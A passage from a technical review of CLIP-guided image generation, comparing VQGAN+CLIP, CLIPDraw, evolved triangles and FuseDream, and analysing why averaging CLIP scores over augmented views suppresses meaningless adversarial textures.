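An earlier version of the method used codebook sampling, which gave every cell a probability for each codebook entry and optimised those probabilities instead of a free vector. The team found this too slow for interactive use. It also tended to settle on particular entries before a penalty could have any effect, so it could not be combined with one.

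A second figure compares codebook sampling, free vectors without the penalty, and free vectors with it on four prompts. Crowson and colleagues find the images made with the penalty more finely detailed and the others muddled. Like the augmentation figure, this one shows one image for each combination of method and prompt and gives no scores.

Lao Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of a penalty of the same form, again on their 32-vector compressor. The Inception Score rose from 165 to 182. This score is high when a classifier can confidently name the subject of each image and the subjects vary across the set. FID barely changed, from 14.5 to 14.6, but the SigLIP score fell from 2.46 to 2.07. The pictures became easier to recognise but matched their prompts slightly less well. VQGAN+CLIP may have the same trade-off, although a penalty on 32 vectors that each affect the whole image could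 behave differently from one on a large grid.

### What the human ratings compare

Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate how well images matched their prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They told raters to score an image that fitted the prompt higher than a better-looking one that didn't. They used 12 prompts and compared VQGAN+CLIP with three models trained specifically to generate images from text: minDALL-E, an independent imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E, and two versions of GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI.

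VQGAN+CLIP received an average rating of 4.6. CLIP-guided GLIDE came second with 3.3, followed by minDALL-E with 2.7 and the other version of GLIDE with 2.3. VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 prompts. The team used the first image VQGAN+CLIP produced for each prompt but picked the best of five for its competitors.

The margin is large, but the test was small and the team chose the prompts itself, drawing on its experience with such models but not knowing how they would respond to these particular prompts. Several prompts specify a painting, a sketch or the style of a named artist, and VQGAN+CLIP was strongest on prompts of this kind. The paper does not give the number of raters, but all 48 averages in its table are multiples of one sixth, after rounding, which suggests six ratings per image.

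The comparison also did not use the full GLIDE system. OpenAI had released only a reduced model, with 941 million parameters including CLIP, compared with the 5 billion that the paper gives for the full system. The team asked for access to the full models but did not get it. Crowson and colleagues are more modest on their project page at EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, where they say the results tend to be worse than those of trained text-to-image models, though far cheaper.

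The ratings are also weak evidence about adversarial textures. They show that VQGAN+CLIP as a whole usually produced what the prompt described, but the test didn't include a version without the augmentations or one without the penalty. The high ratings could be due mainly to VQGAN, the crops or the choice of prompts.

In a smaller check in the same paper, the team generated one image for each of six artists, with prompts such as "a painting by" and the artist's name, and submitted them to Google's reverse image search. In every case, the most similar image was a real painting by that artist, so CLIP was not the only system that could recognize the style. The team notes that the images often lacked cohesion and attributes this to the vague prompts. The grid could also explain it, because small patches can hold an artist's brushwork and colours but not a whole composition. Lao Beyer and colleagues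 similarly remark that the method's limitations are less apparent in artistic images.

### How users changed the stack

Most users worked in notebooks, where they could edit the code and see the effect within minutes. Crowson and colleagues observed that users preferred to change the prompt rather than the algorithm. Many also stopped a run early, painted over the parts they disliked and restarted from the edited picture, which let them remove a meaningless patch before it spread.

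Others changed the stack. One public script offers 11 augmentations and by default uses affine changes, perspective changes, colour jitter and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle covering 10% to 40% of the view. It also adds noise of a different strength to each view. Surprisingly, the default settings include no random crops. Instead, the script shrinks the whole image to CLIP's input size, makes 32 copies and augments each one.

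The script offers some evidence about why crops help. None of the 32 copies is a close-up, so they show almost no detail that a single shrunken image would not. If the script produces good pictures, much of the benefit must come from variation between views. But the script uses VQGAN as its generator, and nobody seems to have compared it with the cropping version under the same settings, so it shows only that other augmentations can replace crops.

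Another developer experimented with where the crops fall. Crops usually favour the centre, which is a problem for panoramas. Sampling the edges more often made wide images less repetitive but also weakened their composition, because no part stood out as the focus. A May 2022 update to the developer's notebook gave larger crops more weight in the loss and introduced "noise bursts", in which the program occasionally makes a sharp increase in the noise it adds to the views, then lets it fade over the following steps. The developer found that these bursts could make the images more vibrant.

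The developer did not explain the bursts. Strong noise may hide fine patterns from CLIP for a while, so that only large shapes affect the score and the detail then has to form again around them. As with most changes that notebook users made, the only evidence is the developer's own judgment of the results.

### Time and memory

VQGAN+CLIP is slow because every step runs the decoder and CLIP forwards and backwards. Crowson and colleagues measured about 935 seconds per image on an Nvidia K80, 654 on a P100, 230 on an RTX 2080 Ti and 188 on a V100. They also write that a run takes less than three minutes in a free Google Colab notebook, but the largest graphics card they describe as easily available there is the K80, on which they measured over 15 minutes. A smaller image or a shorter run might account for the difference. Replicate hosts a copy of a public script, *nerdyrodent/vqgan-clip*, and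 lists a typical time of up to three minutes on an Nvidia T4, at about $0.037 per run.

Memory limits the size of the image. *Notes and observations*, a user's guide to the method, lists 4.8 GB for an image of 300 × 300 pixels, 8.5 GB for 480 × 480 and 24.4 GB for 1280 × 720. These figures correspond to roughly 3 GB for any image, plus about 23 MB for every 1,000 pixels. Crowson and colleagues kept their settings below 11 GB so the program would fit on a K80 GPU, and left out safeguards that needed more memory, such as combining several CLIP models.

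Trained generators were much faster, at 16 seconds per image for minDALL-E and 10 for GLIDE on a V100, but they needed training first. The paper estimates that minDALL-E uses less computing overall than VQGAN+CLIP after about 15,800 images, and GLIDE after about 384,000. This comparison counts no training for VQGAN+CLIP, since VQGAN and CLIP already existed. Direct optimisation clearly needed less computing for a single artist, but either trained model would have needed less over the 10 million uses that the paper reports for commercial sites.

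Replicate's *Feed forward VQGAN-CLIP* describes an attempt to avoid optimising each image separately. Its developers trained a network to turn a prompt directly into a VQGAN grid, using the same CLIP comparison as the training loss. An optional second loss rewards variety among images for the same prompt. The slow optimisation happens once, during training, and each new image then takes a single pass through the network.

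## CLIPDraw: strokes instead of pixels, with and without augmentation

CLIPDraw needs no trained generator. Frans and colleagues restricted the image to brush strokes on a white canvas, whereas VQGAN restricts it to a grid of learned patches. They expected strokes to capture shapes and outlines rather than fine texture. Their June 2021 paper includes one run without augmentation and another with free pixels instead of strokes, which gives some idea of what each safeguard contributes.

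### How the strokes move

Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth line that runs from its first control point to its last and bends towards those in between. It has three to five control points, a width, and a colour with an opacity. The program scatters the strokes at random, then adjusts their widths, colours, opacities and the positions of their control points. The number of strokes and control points stays fixed.

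CLIP takes pixels as input, so the program draws the strokes with diffvg, a differentiable renderer. A stroke covers only part of each pixel along its edge, and the pixel's colour changes smoothly as the edge moves. The renderer can therefore compute how every pixel would change if a control point moved slightly. If darkening the pixels beside a black stroke would raise the CLIP score, the program moves the stroke towards them or widens it.

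At each step the program makes several copies of the drawing, gives each a random perspective shift and then a random crop, and adds up their CLIP scores. In a post about the project, Frans names this augmentation as the key difference from VectorAscent, an earlier project by Ajay Jain that also combined CLIP with diffvg. Frans thinks the augmentation makes the drawings more consistent.

Restricting the image to strokes makes meaningless high-scoring images rarer, because the optimiser has far fewer numbers to adjust. Each stroke has 11 to 15, so 256 strokes have 2,816 to 3,840, compared with 150,528 for an image of 224 × 224 free pixels. By the same rough count as for pixels, there are still over 2,000 independent ways to change the drawing without altering its CLIP vector, so meaningless high-scoring images remain possible.

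### Strokes and pixels compared

Frans and colleagues ran every method for 250 steps on the same prompts, such as "a drawing of a cat" and "sheep wearing a top hat". CLIPDraw used 256 strokes and eight augmented copies per step. The pixel version was identical except that it optimised pixels directly. For the 2022 NeurIPS version of the paper, they added VQGAN and a table of CLIP scores, computed on 64 augmented copies of each finished image. The last column below averages those scores over seven prompts, each with ten random seeds.

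| What the program optimised | Augmentation | Result | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 strokes | 8 copies | Recognisable drawings, often with several copies of the subject | 0.43 |
| 256 strokes | None | Nonsense to people | 0.25 |
| Free pixels | 8 copies | Interesting textures, but no composition of colours and shapes | Unreliable |
| BigGAN's inputs | As in Big Sleep | Usually a single object; failed on prompts outside the generator's range | 0.33 |
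| A VQGAN grid | As in VQGAN+CLIP | High-resolution images, usually of a single object | 0.40 |

The drawings made without augmentation scored well during the run but not on the augmented copies, so much of their score must have depended on one exact framing. The paper does not give their scores during the run, so the size of the drop is unknown.

In this comparison, neither the restriction to strokes nor augmentation was enough alone, probably because each suppresses patterns that the other allows. Crops and tilts penalise a pattern that works in only one position, but a texture that fills the canvas looks much the same in every crop. Strokes make such a texture harder to build, because each stroke has a single colour and a smooth outline. But without augmentation, the optimiser can still tune thousands of positions, widths and colours to a single view.

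The comparison lacks a run with free pixels and no augmentation, so it doesn't show whether augmentation improved the pixel images. The pixel version may also have needed a different learning rate or more than 250 steps, since it had about 40 times as many numbers to adjust. The team judged what the images show itself, based on a figure of examples, and the 2022 version adds no human ratings.

The added scores do not fill these gaps. The pixel column gives the same mean and standard deviation, 0.385 ± 0.009, for five of the seven prompts. Ten random seeds are unlikely to produce that by chance, so the column probably contains a copying error. The pixel entry for the sheep also matches CLIPDraw's exactly. CLIPDraw was optimising this kind of score, so its average of 0.43 is not independent evidence of quality.

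Frans and colleagues also reported that other augmentations made no noticeable difference. Crowson and colleagues, in contrast, attributed separate effects on VQGAN's images to affine changes, perspective changes and noise. Both teams judged by eye, and the choice of augmentation may matter less for images made of strokes. The 2022 paper concludes that simple augmentation "is enough" to get recognisable images from CLIP, but its own pixel run used the same augmentation and failed.

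### Judgements from people and other models

In a follow-up, *StyleCLIPDraw*, Schaldenbrand, Liu and Oh (2021) added a second loss that pulls the strokes towards the style of a sample picture. They kept CLIPDraw's augmentation to avoid "shallow solutions". Looking at examples, they judged the content of their drawings no less recognisable than CLIPDraw's.

In a longer paper on the same system, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2022) asked 139 participants to compare its drawings with CLIPDraw drawings that a separate program had restyled afterwards. Participants preferred the system's drawings for style, by 84.9% to 15.1%. For content, they chose the restyled CLIPDraw drawing in 52.1% of comparisons and the system's drawing in 24.3%. They said both fitted the text equally well in 14.4%, and that neither fitted it in 9.1%.

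The low share of "neither" suggests that augmented strokes usually produce something people can match to the prompt, although each time the team had picked the drawing with the highest CLIP score out of four. The study did not include drawings made without augmentation. It is also a reason to be cautious about CLIPDraw's figure of examples, because the answers the team got from other people did not support the earlier impression that content had not suffered.

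*VectorFusion* (2022) reports scores for CLIPDraw's images from models that took no part in optimising them. The mainstay of the paper is its own system, which also optimises vector shapes but is guided by Stable Diffusion, a trained image generator, instead of CLIP. In the test, a judging model scored 128 captions against each image, and the image passed if its own caption scored highest. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. One judging model was a larger CLIP model from OpenAI (L/14), and the other was OpenCLIP H/14, which other developers trained on different data.

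| Method | Passed with CLIP L/14 | Passed with OpenCLIP H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw, 16 strokes | 58.6% | 47.7% |
| CLIPDraw, 64 strokes | 85.2% | 77.3% |
| VectorFusion, 16 shapes from a random start | 68.0% | 64.1% |
| VectorFusion, 64 shapes from a random start | 76.6% | 69.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, one ordinary image | 67.2% | 69.5% |

With 64 strokes, CLIPDraw scored higher than a single image from Stable Diffusion under both judges. *VectorFusion* describes CLIPDraw's drawings as messy and calls its scores "artificially high" because it optimises a CLIP score. The table partly supports the claim about scores. CLIPDraw lost about 8 percentage points under the judge with different training data, while Stable Diffusion gained 2, so some of CLIPDraw's advantage seems specific to OpenAI's models.

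Still, 77.3% is far above chance, so most of what CLIPDraw produced was evidently not specific to one model. This is weaker evidence than human judgments would be, because OpenCLIP learned by the same contrastive method as CLIP and may share some of its weaknesses, including a strong response to written words.

### The number of strokes

Fewer strokes make a stronger prior. A drawing of 16 strokes has at most 240 adjustable numbers, too few for much texture. In Frans and colleagues' drawings of "The Eiffel Tower", the tower is a few straight lines at 16 strokes. It begins to have a square base and triangular scaffolding at 32 and 64, and with more strokes the drawing gains depth, lighting and a background.

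A stronger prior also limits how well an image can depict its subject. In VectorFusion's test, CLIPDraw's pass rate under OpenCLIP fell from 77.3% to 47.7% when the number of strokes dropped from 64 to 16. VectorFusion's own rate fell much less, perhaps partly because its filled shapes cover more of the canvas than thin strokes do.

In the other direction, a very large number of tiny strokes would amount to free pixels, which produced only textures in the comparison. The drawings presumably stop being recognisable somewhere between 256 strokes and 50,176 pixels, but Frans and colleagues did not test where.

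Another option is to restrict the kind of stroke. In *CLIPDraw++*, Mathur, Marjit and colleagues (2025) use only straight lines, circles and semicircles, with fixed widths and colours. When they put Bézier curves back into the same system, the sketches became noisier and had lower CLIP scores. They suggest that free curves are more general than a sketch requires, so the program needs more of them and is harder to optimise. They settled on three of each shape in every 32 × 32 pixel patch where they placed shapes, and found that using more could make the result worse.

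Mathur and colleagues kept CLIPDraw's crops and perspective shifts, with four copies per step, and added dropout, which randomly leaves out some of the shapes. A dropout probability of 5% gave cleaner sketches than no dropout, while 10% sometimes left them incomplete. Dropout may work much like augmentation, except that it varies the drawing instead of the view. A pattern that depends on every shape no longer scores well when one is missing.

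### Words in the picture

CLIPDraw often writes parts of the prompt into the drawing. For "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appear in a corner. For "Third Eye", versions of both words are scattered across the canvas. The prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by something like "CLIPDRAW".

Writing raises the score because CLIP responds strongly to it, as Fort's pasted labels had shown. Augmentation does not remove the writing, because a word is still legible when it is tilted or when a crop contains all of it. Crops may encourage extra copies of a word, as they can with any other subject. Unlike the VQGAN+CLIP stack, CLIPDraw doesn't mirror its augmented views. Mirroring would reverse the letters in some views and might make writing raise the score less, but Frans and colleagues do not report a test of this.

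Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested how closely CLIP connects a written word with the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched photographs of scenes to pictures of the scenes' written names. The match was correct for 15.58% of the photographs, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 categories. The encoder therefore produces somewhat similar embeddings for the word "playground" on a white background and a photograph of a playground.

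The team then tried to remove the response to spelling from CLIP's vectors. They trained a matrix that maps each 512-number vector to a 256-number vector. The training kept photographs close to their class names and to copies of themselves with a word pasted on, and it pushed pictures of words away from the matching text. They called this version "forget to spell" and trained an opposite version, "learn to spell", to keep only the response to writing.

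Materzyńska and colleagues tested the "learn to spell" and "forget to spell" versions of CLIP by using VQGAN+CLIP to generate images from 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings. They counted a word as detected if a text-recognition program found text that filled more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Compared with "learn to spell", the detection rate was 54.92 percentage points lower with "forget to spell" and 25.43 points lower with ordinary CLIP. "Forget to spell" therefore reduced detection by about 29 points relative to ordinary CLIP.

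Some letters remained, and nonsense prompts still gave textures that looked like writing, though they resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet. Accuracy at recognising ImageNet photographs also fell from 56.72% to 50.37%, so the matrix removed some useful visual information along with the spelling. But it changes the score itself, which is what rewards writing in the image, whereas crops and tilts only change the image CLIP receives.

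### Negative prompts

Frans and colleagues tried to discourage writing and other unwanted features with negative prompts, descriptions the drawing should not match. The program multiplies the drawing's similarity to the negative prompt by 0.3 and subtracts the result from its similarity to the main prompt.

With "Words and text" as a negative prompt, a drawing of "Hashtag" contained fewer words and more faces of the kind seen on social media. Penalising "Purple" and "Red" turned a torii gate green. Penalising "many sailboats" reduced a fleet to a single boat, so a negative prompt can sometimes counter the repetition that crops encourage. These examples are selected successes. Frans writes that they were hard to achieve and that negative prompts usually changed little. The team also looked for a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that would improve any drawing, but did not find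 one.

The arithmetic suggests why a general remedy of this kind is unlikely. Let u be the vector of the drawing, v that of the prompt and n that of the negative prompt, all scaled to length 1. The program then maximises

u · v − 0.3 (u · n) = u · (v − 0.3n).

The right-hand side is the similarity to a single new target, v − 0.3n. A negative prompt therefore changes the direction the optimiser aims for in CLIP's space but does not restrict which images can reach it, so meaningless images can match the new target just as they matched the old one. The negative prompt "A low-quality drawing" would help only if CLIP scored adversarial textures highly for that description, and nothing in its training ensures that.

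### Triangles without gradients

All the methods so far follow CLIP's gradient, so the gradient itself might be at fault. Tian and Ha (2021) partly test this in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*. Their program places transparent triangles on a canvas and improves them by evolution, without computing a gradient through CLIP or the renderer. At each step it tries many slightly different sets of triangles, scores each with CLIP, and uses the scores to estimate which changes help. Each triangle has ten adjustable numbers, six for its corners and four for its colour and opacity. A typical run uses 50 triangles and 2,000 steps.

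Gradients alone do not seem to cause the failure, because Tian and Ha found that evolution also needed several safeguards, including augmentation, to work reasonably well. They average the score over random crops, which they say prevents overfitting and stabilises the optimisation. They also fill the background with random noise and limit each triangle's opacity to 0.1 so that those in front do not hide the rest.

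Tian and Ha then optimised 200 triangles with ordinary gradients and the same safeguards. The images again matched their prompts, so gradients can evidently produce recognisable images when the other conditions are right, though evolution gave clearer shapes and boundaries. When evolution used 200 triangles instead of 50, "a picture of Tokyo" came out poorly, which they tentatively attribute to the difficulty of arranging so many overlapping triangles.

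Gradients may still add some texture of their own. When Tian and Ha fitted triangles to a given picture without CLIP, the gradient version tended to introduce textures that were not in the picture, especially in the background. So the search method seems to affect how much texture appears, even if the high scores for meaningless images come from CLIP.

The test is incomplete because Tian and Ha show no run without crops, under either method. Evolution of this kind is also partly like following a gradient, since it estimates the slope of the score averaged over many small changes to the triangles. This averaging smooths out narrow peaks that an exact gradient could climb. The 50 triangles have only 500 adjustable numbers, far fewer than CLIPDraw's 256 strokes have. If evolved triangles without crops also scored well and showed nothing recognizable, that would be much stronger evidence that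 the problem lies in CLIP's score and not in the gradient.

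## FuseDream: the averaged score as a formula, and tests of it

Big Sleep, VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPDraw all average the CLIP score over several views of an image, and their developers justified this with a sentence or two and a few example pictures. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) gave a formula for this averaged score and compared it with the plain CLIP score. Their system, also called FuseDream, optimises the inputs of BigGAN, the generator that Big Sleep also uses.

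### The AugCLIP score

The AugCLIP score of an image I and a text T is the average CLIP score over all the views that a random augmentation could produce:

s_AugCLIP(T, I) = E[ s_CLIP(T, I′) ], with I′ drawn from π(· | I).

Here I′ is one randomly altered copy of I, π is the probability distribution of such copies, and E is the average over that distribution. There are too many possible copies to compute the average exactly, so at each step the program draws some copies and uses their mean score as an estimate.

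The distribution π determines which images score highly. Liu and colleagues took theirs from DiffAugment, a set of augmentations designed for training GANs, and used random colour changes, shifts, resizing and "cutout". In the code in *diffaugment utils*, cutout blanks out a rectangle and leaves the rest of the image in place, whereas a cutout in the notebooks is a random crop. The colour changes in that code affect brightness, saturation and contrast but not hue. This suits a prompt such as "A photo of a blue dog", because the dog may look paler in some views but stays blue.

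### An unchanged photograph and a dog that stays a dog

Liu and colleagues first tested whether a small change to a real photograph could falsely raise its CLIP score. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and then moves every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the score. The result looked almost identical to the original photograph but had a much higher CLIP score. AugCLIP resisted the same attack. This is a mild test, because the method takes a single step, while generating an image takes hundreds.

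FuseDream's other test is closer to actual use. It started from BigGAN inputs that produced a dog and optimised them for "A photo of a cat". With the plain score, the picture changed slightly in colour but still showed a dog, although its CLIP score rose. With AugCLIP, the dog quickly became a white cat.

The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so BigGAN could produce a recognisable cat that scored about as well as the altered dog. The first run apparently ended at a dog because meaningless changes that raised the score were closer to the starting point than a cat was, not because they raised it more.

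Both runs used BigGAN, so the generator prior did not prevent the failure. Colton and colleagues had reported a similar failure when they scored only the whole image in Big Sleep, but published no pictures of it. The smaller BigGAN in FuseDream makes images 256 pixels wide, barely wider than CLIP's input. If the dog came from that version, the benefit of the views must have come mainly from variation, not extra detail. The comparison covers only one prompt and one starting image.

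### The argument for averaging

The reasoning behind AugCLIP has four steps. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) gives much the same reasoning for an image-editing program that creates its views with random perspective changes.

1. Close to any image there are changes that raise its CLIP score without adding anything a person would recognise.
2. Most of these changes stop working when the view changes.
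3. What a picture depicts survives the same changes of view.
4. An optimiser that maximises the average over views therefore gains more by adding content than by adding meaningless patterns.

Later experiments strongly support the claim that meaningless gains are common. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested CLIP on choosing which of two images is more similar to a third. One version chose correctly 85.1% of the time, but 0.0% of the time after an attacker changed each pixel value of the third image by at most 4/255. When they started from a plain grey image and raised its similarity to the CLIP vector of a photograph, they got only adversarial noise. *FoCLIP* (2025) reports raising the CLIP score of images by 27.3% on average while preserving their visual quality.

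There is also good evidence that such gains depend on the particular view of the image. In the dog example, raising the plain score did not raise AugCLIP by a similar amount. CLIPDraw's drawings made without augmentation scored poorly on augmented copies. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which ordinary adversarial examples often lost their effect after minor transformations.

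Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, measured this dependence in the gradients. They took two random crops of an image and compared the gradients where the crops overlapped. Once the overlap was less than 80%, the cosine similarity fell below 0.1. They attribute this to the vision transformer's fixed grid of patches, because even a tiny shift puts different pixels into each patch and so changes the gradient everywhere. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the gradients stayed consistent when the crops overlapped a lot, so averaging over small shifts may help the convolutional versions of CLIP less.

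But nearly unrelated gradients do not oppose each other. An image has so many pixel values that a pattern can raise the score of one crop without preventing another pattern from raising the score of the next. An optimiser could in principle add up many such patterns until every view scored well.

Augmentation preserves an image's content only to a degree. Liu and colleagues argue that it preserves meaning because CLIP learned from images with different colours, viewpoints and positions. That variety came mostly from the photographs themselves, since the only augmentation in CLIP's training was a random square crop. Presumably few of the photographs had a rectangle missing. The guided-cropping experiment also showed that even very mild crops change how CLIP classifies many photographs. This doesn't defeat the argument, which only requires content to survive augmentation better than meaningless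 patterns do.

It does limit how strong the augmentations can be. The program described in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) is a typical compromise from later work. It rotates each view by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to 10%, scales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.2, alters its colours and adds noise half of the time. A person would still recognise a cat after all of these changes. Replacing every pixel with a random value would destroy any adversarial pattern, as Athalye and colleagues point out, but it would also make the cat unrecognisable.

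### What averaging removes from the gradient

Whether averaging favours content depends on how much of each view's gradient is common to all the views. Let the gradient from view i be

gᵢ = c + rᵢ.

The shared part c is the direction that adds visible content, and it is the same for every view. The residual rᵢ is everything else in that view's gradient. Suppose that residuals average to zero over many images and prompts, that each has variance σ², and that any two residuals from the same image have correlation ρ. The average gradient over n views is c plus the average residual, whose variance is

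(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The first term in the square brackets comes from the n individual residuals, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different residuals. Zhao and colleagues derive an equivalent expression as an upper bound on the variance for crops.

As an invented example, suppose c has length 1 and σ is 10, so that in a single view the meaningless part is ten times as large as the content. The table gives the typical size of the meaningless part after averaging, which is the square root of the variance.

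| Number of views | Meaningless part if ρ = 0 | Meaningless part if ρ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| 256 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 |

With ρ = 0 and 64 views, the variance is 100/64 ≈ 1.56, and the meaningless part shrinks from 10 to 1.25, only slightly larger than the content. With 256 views it is smaller than the content. With ρ = 0.04, the variance at 64 views is 100 × (0.04 + 0.96/64) = 5.5, so the meaningless part is 2.35. Using 256 views reduces it only to 2.09, and no number of views can bring it below 2. The two terms in the parentheses are equal at 24 views. With more views than that, most of the remaining variance comes from the first term, ρ, which extra views cannot reduce.

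The correlation ρ between residuals depends on how the shared part of the gradient is defined. Zhao and colleagues define this part as the average gradient over all possible crops. The residuals of independently drawn crops then have no correlation on average, and averaging over enough crops removes them completely. In the example above, the shared part c is only the part of the gradient that adds visible content. A meaningless pattern that raises the score in every view is therefore part of every residual. This makes ρ positive, and averaging preserves the pattern along with the visible content.

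The similarity between gradients does not show how much of what they share is meaningful. In the example, two single-view gradients have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/101, or 0.01, when ρ is 0. When ρ is 0.04, the expected similarity is about 5/101, or 0.05, and four fifths of what they share is meaningless. Both values are below the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues observed.

Reducing ρ requires views that differ in new ways, rather than more views of the same kind. Adding colour changes to a set of shifts may expose a pattern that survives every shift. Averaging over several CLIP models extends the idea to patterns that survive every augmentation but depend on one model.

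An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this prediction. They made images with different augmentations in AugCLIP and found that each kind affected the result differently, and that using all of them together produced the best-looking images. They also report AugCLIP scores for these images, but they computed the scores with the full set of augmentations, which favours the run that optimised that same score. Their judgement of the pictures is therefore more useful evidence than the scores.

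### A different objective or a better estimate

People often conflate two explanations for averaging. The first is that it changes what the optimiser maximises, from the plain CLIP score to AugCLIP. The second is that more views per step give a more accurate gradient. Crowson and colleagues give the second explanation when they write that averaging reduces the variance of each update.

Without augmentation, the gradient of the CLIP score for a given image and prompt is exact. Sampling error appears only when the program draws random views, and drawing more views reduces it. As the number of views grows, the average of their gradients approaches the exact gradient of AugCLIP, which is a different function from the plain CLIP score.

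A plain gradient can still look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a method for showing which pixels affect a classifier's output, suggests that the function itself may be rough. Ordinary training does nothing to make the gradient vary smoothly, so it may fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. The method averages the gradient over copies of the image with added noise, which gives the gradient of a smoother function.

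Experiments with image classifiers suggest that changing the objective matters more than the number of samples. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, replaced a classifier's score with its average over noisy copies of the image and followed the gradient towards a chosen class. This produced recognisable features of that class, whereas following the gradient of an ordinary classifier without averaging only made the image grainy.

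They usually drew 20 noisy copies per step and also tried 1, 5, 25, 50 and 75. Using more than 20 made little difference, and even with a single copy the image was only "a bit less developed", with fewer ears on a terrier, for instance. Because each step is small, the errors of single copies partly cancel out over 300 steps, as they may have done in Sloan's run with two crops per step.

The strength of the noise had a clearer effect. With strong noise, the optimiser tended to draw one coherent object, and with weak noise it scattered features of the object across the image. Strengthening the noise changes the objective, whereas drawing more copies only improves the estimate of it.

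These results may not apply to CLIP, because Kaur and colleagues used classifiers trained on noisy images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) finds that one noisy copy is enough for meaningful gradients in a classifier trained this way, but not in an ordinary one, and therefore attributes the effect more to the training than to the averaging. CLIP had no such training, so the example of the dog that became a cat is more relevant evidence, though there is much less of it.

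Liu and colleagues also argue that averaging makes the score smoother and so harder to attack, and they cite theoretical work on adding noise. Kaur and colleagues give a version of the result. Let h be any score between 0 and 1, and let h̄ be its average over copies with normally distributed noise of standard deviation τ on each pixel value. If the image x changes by δ, then

h̄(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) + ‖δ‖/τ),

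where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. With τ = 0.5, a change of length 0.25 can raise an averaged score of 0.5 to at most 0.69.

However, changes that people barely notice can be much longer than that. Altering all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives a change of length 6.1, about 12 times τ, and the bound then allows almost any score up to 1. A useful limit on such a change would need enough noise to hide the picture. The result also covers only added noise, which FuseDream's augmentations do not include. It makes the argument for smoothing more plausible but does not explain why AugCLIP resisted the attack on the photograph.

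### Adversarial objects that survive changes of view

The most serious objection to the argument for averaging is that researchers had already used the same average to make stronger adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call their method expectation over transformation. It searches for an altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where x is the original image, y is a wrong class, t is a random transformation, and d measures the visible difference between the two images after the same transformation. The weight λ sets how strongly the program penalises visible changes. Apart from this penalty, the formula has the same structure as AugCLIP, with a classifier's log-probability in place of the CLIP score.

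They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a random wrong class, and tested each result under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shift, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier chose the intended wrong class in 96.4% of these views. They then made 200 adversarial surfaces for virtual 3D objects by treating the camera's position and the lighting as part of the transformation. These succeeded in 83.4% of views.

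Athalye and colleagues made objects with a 3D printer, including a turtle and a baseball. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball as an espresso 59% of the time. People could still identify both objects. Athalye and colleagues concluded that defences based on random transformations of the input "are not secure".

So a meaningless pattern can survive changes of view, and an optimiser that maximises an average over views will find one if nothing better is available. Work by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They average over crops to strengthen barely visible changes that make other models misread a photograph. Those crops share a direction that fools models rather than content that a person could see.

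Two differences between the tasks partly answer the objection. Athalye and colleagues penalised visible changes, so the optimiser could not turn the turtle into a picture of a rifle. FuseDream has no such penalty, so its optimiser could turn the dog into a cat. BigGAN also produces a limited range of images, while the adversarial photographs could use any pixel values.

Athalye and colleagues also found that a change to an image generally had to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. Surviving rotation alone took a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifts and scaling together. Averaging therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to raise the score with meaningless changes. Where the subject is easy to draw, as a cat is in BigGAN, that may be enough to make drawing it the easier way to raise the score. When the pixels were optimized directly, CLIPDraw's augmentation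 still led only to textures.

### Captions that CLIP finds and another model does not

A pattern that survives every view may still fail with a different model, so a held-out scorer can reveal false gains that averaging missed. Liu and colleagues ran such a test on 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each generated image, a judging model had to pick the right caption from a list that also contained 99 captions of other images, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time. They did this with CLIP and with an older retrieval model that was not used in the optimisation.

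| Images | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, other model | Difference in points | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9% | 28.8% | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| FuseDream, k = 5, 256 pixels | 96.4% | 65.6% | 30.9 | 21.2 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% | −26.4 | 27.3 |

CLIP matched Big Sleep's images to their captions more often than it matched real photographs to theirs, but the other model matched fewer than a third of Big Sleep's images correctly. Much of what raised Big Sleep's CLIP score was evidently specific to CLIP. Both models matched FuseDream's images more often than Big Sleep's, and the other model's success rate on them came within about three points of its rate on real photographs.

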